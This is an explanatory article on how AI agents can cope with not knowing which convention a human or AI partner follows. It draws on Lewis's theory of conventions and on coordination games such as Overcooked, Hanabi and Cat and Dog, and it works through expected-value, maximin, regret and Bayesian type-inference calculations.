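# What AI agents should do when unsure which convention a human partner follows

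## Conventions, partners and the games used to study them

A convention is one of several workable ways for partners to coordinate, and it works only if both partners follow it. Drivers keep to the right in some countries and to the left in others, and two cooks in a narrow kitchen get used to circling the table in the same direction. An AI agent that meets a new partner, whether a person or another program, may have a full description of the task and still be unable to tell in advance which convention the partner follows. Research on this problem draws on philosophy, game theory and reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward), and much of it uses a few small cooperative games.

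### What a convention is

The standard account of conventions comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). Lewis starts from coordination problems, in which each person's best action depends on what the others do, their interests mostly coincide, and at least two combinations of actions would suit everyone well enough. On his first, rough definition, a regularity in behaviour is a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do. His fuller definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, adds two requirements. Everyone's conformity, expectations and preferences must be common knowledge, meaning that each person knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. There must also be another regularity, incompatible with the first, that people would want to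 follow if the others did.

A convention is arbitrary because it has a rival that would work as well if everyone followed it. For driving on the right, the rival is driving on the left. The highway patrol punishes Americans who drive on the left, but Lewis thinks this makes no important difference, because he would drive on the left anyway if he expected everyone else to.

Lewis's other example is the dropped telephone call. In Oberlin, Ohio, where he grew up, local calls used to go dead after three minutes. If both parties rang back, both got a busy signal, and if both waited, nothing happened. Residents settled on a rule that the original caller rings back. Lewis notes that other rules might have worked almost as well, such as having the person called ring back, or the alphabetically first of the two, or even the older. The Oberlin rule was slightly more convenient because the original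 caller might still remember the number, but this advantage was much smaller than the benefit of both parties following the same rule. Many real conventions are likewise only partly arbitrary. A convention is purely arbitrary if partners could swap it for another without any loss.

Lewis also uses the telephone to show that a single success reveals little about which convention people are following. Suppose that Ann rang Ben yesterday, the line dropped, and Ann rang back. Today Ben rings Ann and the line drops again. "Ann rings back" and "the original caller rings back" both fit what happened yesterday, but today the first rule has Ann ring back and the second has Ben do it. Lewis thinks people mostly avoid this problem because they notice the same analogies and ignore the rest, and because varied precedents rule out some of the readings. An agent that has seen its partner succeed only once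 may not notice the same analogies as its partner, and may lack varied precedents.

### Why payoffs alone cannot choose

Two drivers meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and each then gets a payoff of 1.

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

Both matching cells are equilibria because neither driver can do better by changing course alone. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the partner keeps right. Keeping right then has an expected payoff of *p* and keeping left has 1 − *p*, so the agent should keep right exactly when *p* is above one half. But *p* depends on what the partner expects the agent to do, and the partner faces the same problem. Swapping "left" and "right" leaves the table unchanged, so any argument from the payoffs for keeping right is equally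 an argument for keeping left.

Game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to solve this problem in 1988 with a general theory of how rational players select an equilibrium. In a symmetric case like this one, their theory has each player choose at random, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Two drivers who each toss a coin match half the time. Real drivers match far more often, so they must be using something besides the payoffs, either a shared psychology or past experience.

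The economist Thomas Schelling had already described one such source in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people when and where they would go to meet a friend in New York City if they could not arrange it beforehand, and most answered noon at Grand Central Station. The station stands out, even though a meeting there is worth no more than one elsewhere. Schelling called such an option a focal point. Lewis adds that a focal option could even be uniquely bad, so long as people notice what makes it unique and expect each other to notice it.

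Philosophers have objected that prominence explains less than it seems to. Margaret Gilbert argued that an option's prominence gives nobody a reason to choose it unless they can assume that others will choose it too. Brian Skyrms asked how that assumption could ever become common knowledge. The problem is more pressing between a person and a program, which may not find the same things prominent, than between two New Yorkers, who visibly manage to coordinate.

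How confident someone must be about a partner's choice also depends on the payoffs. In the driving table, anything above one half is enough. Lewis gives a harsher case, in which matching on option A scores 3 and matching on option B scores 1. Choosing A while the partner chooses B scores −26, and choosing B while the partner chooses A scores 0. If the partner chooses A with probability *p*, option A is better only if 3*p* − 26(1 − *p*) exceeds 1 − *p*, which requires *p* above 0.9. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that the partner will choose A should therefore choose B, even though matching on A scores higher.

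### Goals, ability and conventions

Partners can fail to coordinate because their conventions clash, but also because one has misjudged the other's goal or ability. For example, a kitchen robot may see its human partner walk past the onions towards the plates while a pot still needs filling. The person may be working on a different order, in which case the robot is wrong about the goal. The person may not have noticed the half-full pot, or may be too slow to fill it in time, in which case the robot has misjudged ability. Or the person may assume that whoever stands nearest the plates does the serving, while the robot's policy assigns the roles the other way round. Only this last case is a problem of convention, because both partners want the same soup, both can make it, and they would coordinate if just one of them switched roles.

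A robot can correct a mistake about the goal by learning more about the order, and a mistake about ability by estimating the person's skill more realistically. Neither helps it choose between two divisions of labour that work equally well, because it can know its partner's goal and ability and still be unsure which convention the partner follows.

In experiments the three are harder to separate. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) partly separated them in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They trained one agent with the simulated person later used as the test partner, and took its score as a gold standard for what a team with that partner could achieve. The partner's limited skill already lowers the gold standard, so it cannot fully explain why another agent scores below it. That agent must be acting on wrong expectations, which may concern the partner's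 conventions but may also be an overestimate of the partner's skill.

### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Two research problems cover most of this topic. One is ad hoc teamwork, the problem of building an agent that cooperates with teammates it has never met and cannot control. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions behind it. The agent has had no chance to train with its teammates or to arrange roles or signals with them. It cannot rewrite their policies, though its actions may influence what they do. And everyone shares a common objective, even if some teammates also have aims of their own. The survey's running example is drop-in soccer, where strangers form a team on the spot. Peter Stone and colleagues' original 2010 statement of the problem also required that every teammate be able to contribute to the task.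 The definition therefore removes some of the doubt about teammates' goals, by assuming a shared objective, and about their ability, by requiring that they can contribute.

A fixed-convention partner follows one convention whatever the agent does, while an adaptive partner can change convention in response to the agent.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) frame zero-shot coordination as a problem for several developers whose agents will have to work together in situations that nobody can specify beforehand, as with self-driving cars from rival firms. The developers may agree on a general training rule but nothing more specific. They train their agents separately, and the agents meet with no time to adjust. In one example, two strangers each pull one of ten identical levers and earn 1 point if they pick the same one. With no shared labels for the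 levers, they can only choose at random, for an expected score of 0.1. They can't use focal points like Grand Central, because those depend on names and associations that both parties already share.

Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. For Hu and colleagues, ad hoc teamwork is mainly about learning what teammates are like during the interaction, and it has to cope with arbitrary teammates, whereas a zero-shot agent need only do well with others built for the zero-shot setting. A human partner fits awkwardly into their version of zero-shot coordination, since a person has not agreed to any training rule. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) treat separately trained agents as a proxy for the independent reasoning of humans. Only tests with people can show whether success with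 the proxy carries over to them.

### Training partners and test partners

A policy is a rule that determines an agent's next action, or the odds of each action, from everything the agent has observed so far. In self-play, developers pair an agent with a copy of itself and train the two together. On the driving table, both could learn to keep left or both could learn to keep right, depending on chance early in training, and either way the pair scores a perfect 1. Cross-play pairs an agent with one trained separately. If half of a developer's training runs ended on the left and half on the right, two runs picked at random would match only about half the time. A high self-play score with a low cross-play score is therefore a sign of arbitrary conventions, which are one reason self-play agents do badly with people. For games with two different roles, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in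 *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, compute the cross-play score by having each agent play each role and averaging the two results.

The best response to a partner, or to a set of partners, is the policy that scores highest on average with them. If seven drivers in ten keep right and the agent cannot tell which ones do, the best response is always to keep right, which scores 0.7 on average but fails with the other three drivers.

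To train a best response to people, developers need a program that plays like a person for as many games as the training takes. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, in which a program learns from records of human play to predict what a person did in each situation, then acts on its predictions. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of their test kitchens, divided the records in two, and trained one clone on each half. One clone served as a practice partner and the other as the human proxy, a program that stands in for a person in tests. Using separate clones meant that an agent could not score well merely by memorising its practice partner. The clones imitated people only roughly and sometimes got stuck, for instance by walking into each other repeatedly, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck clone take a random action.

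### Overcooked, Hanabi, and Cat and Dog

Carroll and colleagues also built the kitchen, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small grid. At each time step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and carry it to a serving counter, which earns the team 20 points. They repeat this, and their score is the total number of points earned in 400 time steps.

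What the cooks have to agree on depends on the floor plan. One kitchen is so cramped that they constantly collide. Another is a ring, where they must get past each other to move between opposite corners. In a third, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In a fourth, pairs do better if they pass onions across a central counter instead of carrying them around it, but this works only if one cook is waiting on the other side.

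Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but never their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. In the two-player game each player holds five cards, and the team tries to build up each colour in order from 1 to 5. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared hint tokens. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order. It recovers a hint token when a player discards a card or completes a colour with its 5. The final score is the number of cards played successfully, at most 25, but it drops to zero if the team loses all its lives.

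Hints are too scarce to describe every card in full, so experienced partners give them extra meaning. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu and colleagues) gives the example of a player who points to a card and says "green". A partner who reads the hint literally learns only that the card is green. If the two have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, the partner also learns that it is safe to play. A player who assumes this agreement with a partner who never made it will eventually lose a life.

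Cat and Dog, a toy game from the same paper, reduces the problem to one move per player. Alice sees an animal, equally likely to be a cat or a dog, on her side of a wall. She can turn on a lamp on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice affects the score. She can also remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal too, which loses the pair 5 points, or end the game at once, which gains them 1 point. If the game continues, Bob names an animal or declines to guess. The pair gain 10 points if he is right, lose 10 if he is wrong, and gain 0.5 if he declines.

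| Alice | Bob | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | No move | 1 |
| Removes the wall | Names the animal he sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Signals with the lamp | Guesses, using Alice's code | 10 |
| Signals with the lamp | Guesses, using the opposite code | −10 |
| Signals with the lamp | Declines to guess | 0.5 |

"On means cat, off means dog" and "on means dog, off means cat" are equally good codes, so the choice between them is a purely arbitrary convention. If Bob has no idea which code Alice is using, his guess is worth 0 on average, and he does slightly better by declining to guess. Removing the wall requires no code.

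The games also differ in how much time players have to learn a partner's convention. Alice and Bob meet once, and Alice has finished acting by the time Bob sees the lamp. Hanabi players can learn a partner's habits from the hints and plays made during a game. Overcooked players have hundreds of time steps to watch each other and adjust.

An agent that does not know its partner's convention can watch what the partner does. It can also probe, choosing an action partly to learn from the partner's reaction, or signal, choosing an action partly to tell the partner about its own plan or knowledge. If the two can talk, it can ask. It can fall back on a safe default, a policy that gives an acceptable result whichever convention the partner follows. Or it can commit to one convention and leave the partner to adapt.

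## When probing, signalling, playing safe or committing pays

A safe default gives up some points in every round. A probe or a signal risks points now but may recover them later if the partner stays long enough. Once an agent can quantify the payoffs and its doubt about the partner, choosing between a safe default, a probe and a signal is a decision under uncertainty. Cat and Dog is small enough to work through by hand.

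### One round

Suppose Alice has a code in mind, and let *q* be the probability that Bob uses the same one. If Bob always guesses, signalling with the lamp earns 10 with probability *q* and −10 otherwise, which averages

10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10.

Removing the wall earns 5 whichever code Bob uses, so signalling is better only if *q* is above 0.75. Even if Alice thinks there is a two-in-three chance that Bob shares her code, signalling is worth only 3.3, so she should remove the wall.

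Bob needs less confidence to guess than Alice needs to signal, because his alternative is worse. Once he is looking at the lamp, his only alternative to guessing is to decline, which is worth 0.5. If he thinks his guess is right with probability *r*, guessing is worth 20*r* − 10, which is more than 0.5 when *r* is above 0.525. So if both are 60 per cent confident that they share a code, Alice should not signal, but Bob should guess if she does.

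Alice also has to consider how confident Bob is. If he is less than 52.5 per cent confident, he will decline, and her signal will earn 0.5 no matter how good her own reasons for the code are. She would do better to end the game for 1, and better still to remove the wall.

The same calculation works for any number of conventions. To find an action's expected value, the agent multiplies the probability it assigns to each convention by the reward the action would bring with a partner who follows that convention, then adds up the results.

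### Several rounds

Now suppose Alice and Bob play *T* rounds. Bob uses the same code throughout, one of two that are equally likely, and both players see the result of each round. Alice's first signal has an even chance of working, so it earns 0 on average. Either result tells her Bob's code, so she can earn 10 in every later round. Signalling first therefore earns 10(*T* − 1) on average, compared with 5*T* for removing the wall every time.

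| Rounds | Remove the wall every time | Signal first, then use Bob's code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 50 | 90 |

The two plans tie over two rounds, and learning does better over three or more. If Alice is going to signal, she should do it in the first round, because she learns nothing about Bob's code from his answers with the wall removed, and each round she delays earns 5 instead of 10. If she already leans towards one code, she should signal whenever *T* exceeds 4(1 − *q*). When *T* is 1, this gives the 0.75 threshold again.

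Hayler and colleagues built a game similar to the ten-round case. It uses levers and shapes instead of animals and a lamp, and players who always reveal the answer are guaranteed a total of 50. They point out that a policy that avoids every arbitrary convention will score the 50 but never form a convention during the game. They consider this a lesser fault than relying on a convention that the partner may not share. That is clearly right for one round, but over ten rounds with a Bob who keeps his code, the cautious policy gives up 40 points on average.

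Learning is unusually quick here because there are only two codes, so a failure is as informative as a success. Suppose instead that Bob always pulls the same one of ten levers, and Alice learns only whether they matched. Each failure rules out only one lever, and she will fail 4.5 times on average before finding his. Learning the code also depends on Bob using one at all. If he answered "dog" whatever the lamp showed, Alice couldn't tell after one round.

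### Costlier errors and irreversible ones

Suppose a wrong guess loses *L* points instead of 10. In a single round, signalling has a higher expected score than removing the wall only if *q*, the chance of a right guess, is above (*L* + 5)/(*L* + 10). Over several rounds with two equally likely codes, learning the code has a higher expected score than removing the wall each time only if the number of rounds, *T*, is above 1 + *L*/10.

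| Cost of a wrong guess | Confidence needed in a single round | Rounds from which learning wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 3 |
| 50 | 92% | 7 |
| 100 | 95% | 12 |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 102 |

A long enough interaction can make up for even a very large loss from a mistake, as long as the players can carry on afterwards. If a wrong guess loses 10 points and ends the game, half of all first signals lead to a total of 10*T* and half to −10. The average is 5*T* − 5, which is below 5*T* for every *T*. Extra rounds no longer help, because a wrong guess ends the game before Alice can use what she learned. She needs some prior reason to favour one code. With *q* = 0.6, for instance, signalling does better in games of five or more rounds.

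In Hayler and colleagues' Brittle Bridge game, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. Each turn of delay subtracts 1 point, while a collapse subtracts 1,000 and ends the game. An agent unsure whether its partner intends to wait should step on only if this raises the chance of a collapse by less than about 1 in 1,000 for each turn saved.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees try every kind of behaviour and assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. They instead treat each round's payoff as the chance of getting through that round without catastrophe, and multiply the payoffs together. Someone who takes a 1 per cent risk a hundred times has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving. They prove that in general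 an algorithm must either keep consulting a mentor or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But when the mentor's way of acting is learnable, the learner can consult less and less often and still do nearly as well as the mentor. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to tasks in which the learner's actions change its situation, sometimes permanently. A partner with an unknown convention may not know the right action, as a mentor does, but Bob knows his own code and can act as the mentor on that point.

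### A partner who also switches

So far Bob has kept his code, which makes him a fixed-convention partner. Suppose instead that he and Alice each respond to a failure by adopting the other's code. They swap codes and fail again, then swap back and fail a third time. Half of all pairs start out matched and earn 10*T*, and the other half lose 10*T*, so the average is 0 however long they play.

Alice could have avoided this by committing to her original code. If Bob always switches codes after a failure, she earns 10(*T* − 1) by keeping hers, the same as she would earn by switching if Bob never did. So after a failure, she should keep her code if she thinks Bob is more likely than not to switch his, and otherwise switch hers.

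If Alice cannot tell whether Bob adapts, she can keep her code after a success and toss a coin after each failure to decide whether to change it. As long as Bob cannot predict the toss, they have a 50% chance of matching in the next round, whether or not he switches. The economists Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller analysed a similar problem with two learners. If Bob also sticks with whatever has just worked, Alice's average total over *T* rounds is 10*T* − 20(1 − 1/2^*T*). She averages 12.5 points over three rounds, compared with 15 for removing the wall, and 21.25 over four, compared with 20. Not knowing whether Bob adapts therefore means that the game must last one round longer before learning earns more than removing the wall, and it lowers her total over a long game by about 10 points.

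### What information is worth

*Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 2013) uses the classical definition of the value of information, which is the expected improvement in future decisions from having it. For a free and perfectly reliable report of Bob's code, this is the average score Alice would get by choosing after the report, minus the best average she could get without it. In one round at even odds, the report is worth 10 − 5 = 5. If she is already 90 per cent sure of the code, signalling without the report averages 8, so the report adds only 2.

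Asking Bob which code he uses is most valuable when it is too risky for Alice to find out by trying. If Bob keeps his code, his report is worth 10 over two rounds and still 10 over a hundred, because Alice would learn the code in the first round anyway and the report only spares her one risky guess. If an error loses *L*, the report is worth 5*T* or (*L* + 10)/2, whichever is smaller. If Alice does not know whether Bob adapts and would otherwise toss coins, it is worth nearly 20 in a long game. If a wrong guess ends the game, it is worth 5*T*, which grows without limit as the game gets longer.

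A probe can be valued in the same way. Signalling in the first round loses 5 points on average and gains 5 in each of the *T* − 1 rounds that follow. An agent that looks only one round past the probe will find no net gain from probing, even with a hundred rounds left.

Exact calculations quickly become impossible in larger tasks. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists short lookahead and value-of-information estimates among the ways to approximate the best plan. It also explains that an agent among other agents must keep a belief about their policies as well as about the task. Georgios Chalkiadakis and Craig Boutilier's learning method is based on such beliefs.

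Whether to ask also depends on when the agent needs the answer. Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, study an agent that can ask a teammate about its goal, which uses up a turn for both of them. In their example, the teammate is walking across a grid towards one of two goals, and the agent wants to reach the other. The teammate may take up to five steps before a move reveals its goal. If the agent could make a wrong move from step four onwards, a question may be worth asking at steps four and five. If it cannot go wrong before step seven, it should just watch, because the teammate's moves will have revealed the goal by then. The teammate usually reveals its goal sooner, after an average of three steps for one goal and two for the other, so Macke and colleagues plan the agent's questions around the average case. They study uncertainty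 about goals, but an agent unsure of a convention should likewise not spend a turn asking about it if its partner's actions will reveal it in time.

### Maximin and regret

All of this requires a value for *q*, and an agent meeting a stranger may have no good basis for choosing one. It can instead use one of two rules that don't need *q*. Under maximin, the agent picks the action with the best worst-case payoff. Under minimax regret, it compares each action's payoff with what it could have got had it known the partner's convention, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest.

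| Alice's action | Bob shares her code | Bob uses the other code | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | 10 | −10 | −10 | 20 |
| Removes the wall | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ends the game | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Maximin and minimax regret both lead Alice to remove the wall. Neither rule uses *q*, so their choice differs from the expected-value choice when she has good information about Bob. At *q* = 0.9, signalling is worth 8 on average, but both rules still lead her to take the 5.

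Neither rule always favours caution. If Bob keeps his code for *T* rounds, the worst outcome of signalling first is one failure followed by successes, for a total of 10*T* − 20. This beats the 5*T* from playing safe when there are at least five rounds, so even an Alice who considers only the worst case should then signal. If she picks her first code by tossing a coin and judges the plan by its average over the toss, she should signal when there are at least three rounds. Her average is then the same whichever code Bob uses, so the worst case is no longer worse than the average.

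Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) prove a general version of this in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*. For a finite set of possible partners, the maximin policy is also a best response to the least favourable mixture of those partners. In the repeated lamp game, that mixture is an even split between the two codes.

Maximin and minimax regret agree in Cat and Dog because Alice could earn the same 10 with either Bob if she knew his code. They can disagree when some partners allow much higher scores than others. Villin and colleagues give an example from a three-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. With a partner who always defects, nobody can earn more than 3. The policy they trained for maximin earned that 3 by mostly defecting, but fell as much as 9 points short of the best possible score with other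 partners. The policy trained for minimax regret had a worst-case score of 2.26, but was never more than 3.79 points short.

Under maximin, one hopeless partner can therefore determine how the agent treats everyone. Villin and colleagues recommend maximin where a score below some level is intolerable, as in surgery. Minimising the worst regret avoids this problem, because a partner with whom every policy does equally badly adds no regret. But to calculate regret, a developer must first work out the best response to each partner, which takes a lot of computation. *ROTATE* (2025) also limits the influence of hopeless partners, by minimising the worst regret over competent teammates only. Zero regret would require a single policy that is a best response to every one of those teammates, which is impossible in a single round of Cat and Dog because no policy earns 10 with both Bobs.

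Villin and colleagues also trained agents for a version of *Overcooked* and tested them with unfamiliar partners. Averaged over two kitchens, the agent trained for maximin scored 66 with its worst partner, compared with 34 for an agent trained on an even mixture of partners and 7 for a self-play agent. It also had the highest average score, 196 compared with 151 and 117. But the maximin agent outscored the even-mixture agent on average with the *training* partners too. No agent can beat a true best response to the even mixture on that average, so some of the maximin agent's advantage must come from easier training. The comparison is therefore better evidence for worst-case training as a practical method than for maximin as a principle.

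Options with the same average score can also differ in risk. In another small game that Hayler and colleagues use, a pair that plays safe always earns 8. A pair relying on a convention might earn 10 four times in five and 0 otherwise, which also averages 8. An agent that maximises expected value is indifferent between the two, but one that maximises its worst-case score (maximin) would play safe.

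Some safe defaults sacrifice no reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) includes a game in which one action always yields 1, while another yields 0 if the partner makes a particular choice and 1 otherwise. If the partner makes that choice one time in a hundred, the second action yields 0.99 on average, so even the slightest doubt about the partner is enough reason to take the first.

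### Risk dominance and payoff dominance

Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection includes two further tests, which compare equilibria instead of single actions. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player earns more in it. Risk dominance concerns how much players lose if they predict each other's actions wrongly. In a symmetric game with two options, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either option.

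In Lewis's harsh example, where a failed attempt at the better option A loses 26 points, A is payoff-dominant. B is risk-dominant by a wide margin, since at even odds A averages −11.5 and B averages 0.5. The usual illustration is the stag hunt. *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) defines it as a choice between a safe action with a certain payoff and a risky one whose payoff rises as more people join in. If hunting hare always yields 3, and hunting stag yields 4 with company and 0 alone, then stag is payoff-dominant and hare is risk-dominant. A hunter needs to be more than 75 per cent sure that the other will hunt stag before doing the same, which is the confidence Alice needs before using the lamp.

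In Cat and Dog, payoff dominance favours a shared code, with a payoff of 10, over removing the wall, with a payoff of 5. But there are two such codes, and payoff dominance does not determine which one Alice should use. The formal test for risk dominance does not fully carry over, because it depends on what each player would lose by deviating alone, and once the wall is gone Bob loses nothing by reading the lamp differently. The even-odds comparison still applies, and it favours removing the wall. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority in their 1988 theory, but Harsanyi reversed the order in 1995. The later view is more useful for an agent with no history with its partner.

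These results also depend on attitude to risk. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace the expected payoff with (1/β) log E[e^(β*R*)], where *R* is the payoff and a negative β gives more weight to bad outcomes. If Alice is 90 per cent sure of Bob's code, signalling is worth 8 at β = 0, about 5.1 at β = −0.1 and only 0.75 at β = −0.2, so a modest dislike of risk is enough to make her choose the wall again. Earlier work on large populations whose members keep adjusting to one another and occasionally make mistakes had found that risk-neutral populations tend to end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Mohammadi and colleagues show that enough appetite for risk moves such a population to the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and enough aversion moves it to the maximin one.

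### The variables that settle the choice

An agent should consider the length of the interaction together with the harm a mismatch would do. In *Overcooked*, two cooks who step into each other's way lose a few of their 400 time steps, and the same situation soon comes round again, so an agent can experiment. Experimenting with a partner's hints is riskier in *Hanabi*, where a misread hint can lose a life, and the danger grows as lives run out.

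An agent has a reason to commit to its own convention when that convention is worth more than its partner's. Suppose matching on Alice's code still earns 10 points but matching on Bob's earns only 8, and they have just failed once. Alice could adopt Bob's code and earn 8 in each remaining round. If she is sure that Bob will give way after one more failure, she could instead keep her own code, losing 10 points now and earning 10 in each later round. Holding out is better only if more than ten rounds remain, or more than five if Bob's code is worth 6. If the codes were worth the same, holding out would never be better. This all assumes that Bob adapts. If he never gives way, Alice loses 10 points in each round she holds out, when she could have earned 8.

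Talking can make most of these calculations unnecessary if it reduces the payoff only slightly. At the original payoffs, Alice should ask Bob for his code before a single round if asking reduces the payoff by less than 5 points, and before a longer game if it reduces it by less than 10. That assumes he understands the question, answers truthfully and then does what he said.

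## Finding out a partner's convention by watching and probing

Some partners cannot answer a question about their convention, and others follow one without being able to describe it. An agent can still learn the convention from what they do. It can watch them while it works on the task, which takes no extra effort, or probe, which usually takes some.

### Bayes' rule and lists of types

To learn by watching, an agent needs a list of conventions the partner might follow, a starting probability for each one (the prior), and an estimate of how often someone following each convention would take each action. Whenever the partner acts, the agent updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each convention's probability by the chance that a follower of that convention would take that action, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

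Suppose an agent shares the ring-shaped kitchen with a person who usually circles it either clockwise (convention A) or anticlockwise (convention B), but sometimes goes the other way when that is much shorter. A person who follows A sets off clockwise 80 per cent of the time, and one who follows B does so 30 per cent of the time. The agent initially considers both conventions equally likely. It then sees the person set off clockwise. Multiplying each convention's starting probability by the chance of a clockwise trip gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for A and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for B, so the probability of A rises to 0.40/0.55, or 73 per cent. A second clockwise trip raises it to 88 per cent and a third to 95. If the third trip is anticlockwise instead, the probability falls to 67 per cent, lower than it was after the first trip.

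If an option needs 75 per cent confidence, as Alice's lamp did, the agent should therefore hold back after one clockwise trip and go ahead after two. This assumes that each trip is independent evidence. If the person went clockwise both times because something was blocking the other side, the agent learns almost nothing new from the second trip.

Researchers on ad hoc teamwork call each entry on such a list a type. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) defines a type as any program that takes the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each possible next action. Always going clockwise is one type, and copying the agent's last direction is another.

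The algorithm Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA) combines Bayes' rule with planning. For each possible action, the agent considers the partner's possible replies, its own next actions, the replies to those, and so on. It weights each of these futures by its current beliefs and the types' predictions, then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The calculation accounts for how each reply would change the agent's beliefs, so the expected payoff of an action that would reveal the partner's type includes the benefit of better decisions later. The number of futures grows exponentially with search depth, so in practice programmers limit the depth or consider only a sample of futures.

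Albrecht and colleagues tested HBA in 78 simple two-player games, many of them with conflicting interests. They gave it ten possible types for the other player, always including the true one, which it often identified within three to five rounds. The choice of prior could still affect the agent's payoffs much later, because it influenced the agent's first few actions and the other player adapted to them. The agent consistently got higher payoffs when its prior favoured types it could do well with.

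A developer can write the types by hand, generate them from a description of the task, or learn them from experience. PLASTIC, a framework by Samuel Barrett, Peter Stone and colleagues, learns them from experience, though users can add expert knowledge. Barrett describes two versions in *Making Friends on the Fly*. PLASTIC-Model learns a model of each past teammate and plans with whichever models fit the new teammate. PLASTIC-Policy keeps a policy for each past team and reuses the most suitable one.

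Mirsky and colleagues explain how PLASTIC-Policy recognises a team. For each past team, the agent finds the recorded moment most like the present one and looks up what happened next. The more closely that matches what has just happened, the higher the probability the agent gives that team. This avoids planning through every possible position, which is impractical in a game like soccer. Planning with separate models works better when familiar kinds of player appear in a new combination, because the agent can identify each player individually.

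PLASTIC assumes that the agent can see the whole situation and that its teammates do not learn from it over time. *RecBayes* (2025) describes successors that relax the first assumption. One, BOPA, identifies a team from changes in the situation when the agent cannot see its teammates' actions. Another, PO-GPL, relies on the teammates' actions when the agent sees only part of the situation.

### When the true type is not on the list

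Bayes' rule compares the types on the list only with one another, so a high probability for one type means only that the others fit worse, as Albrecht and colleagues stress. Suppose the person follows a third convention that is not on the list, and does something that a follower of A would do 10 per cent of the time and a follower of B 1 per cent of the time. If the agent initially considered A and B equally likely, it will be 99 per cent sure of A after two such actions, although a follower of A would have done both only once in a hundred times.

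Some errors in an agent's list of possible partner types do no harm. In one example, a partner alternates left, right, left, right, and the pair complete their task as soon as they choose the same side. The agent's list contains one type that always chooses right and another that repeats left, right, right. Neither type describes the partner correctly, but both choose right in the second round, so the pair match by then at the latest. If the only type on the list instead alternates starting with right, the agent expects to match the partner in every round but always chooses the opposite side, and the pair never complete the task.

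The agent can guard against this by checking whether even its best type fits the partner. In the method of Albrecht and colleagues, the agent generates actions that the type would probably have taken in the same situations and compares them with what the partner did. If a partner of that type would be very unlikely to produce so large a discrepancy, the agent rejects the type. It can then try a new list of types or fall back on a safe default such as a maximin policy. The agent can also include a type that learns the partner's behaviour from scratch. This type's predictions are vague at first but improve until they are better than those of the wrong types.

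Learning from scratch takes time that the agent may not have. *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) adds transfer learning to PLASTIC-Policy, so the agent adapts what it knows about past teammates to a new one. The agent performed better than plain PLASTIC-Policy or nearly as well. Barrett had already used transfer learning to build models of new teammates from limited information.

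An agent that correctly identifies its partner's type can still respond badly if partners of that type differ. Two people may both circle clockwise, one quickly and one slowly, and an agent that has practised only with the quick one may keep colliding with the slow one. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) points out that most methods ignore such differences when they train a response to a type, which makes the response less reliable.

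### Partners who change, and learned summaries of behaviour

The usual form of Bayes' rule also assumes that the partner never changes type. Suppose the list contains a type that always chooses A and one that always chooses B, and the partner switches between them at random. Once the partner has made both choices, both types have a probability of zero and the agent can no longer predict anything. Albrecht and colleagues show that adding up the probabilities of the partner's choices under each type, instead of multiplying them, solves this case but causes errors in others. If the partner always chooses A and the list also includes a type that chooses at random, the agent's probability for the correct type settles at two-thirds, however long it watches.

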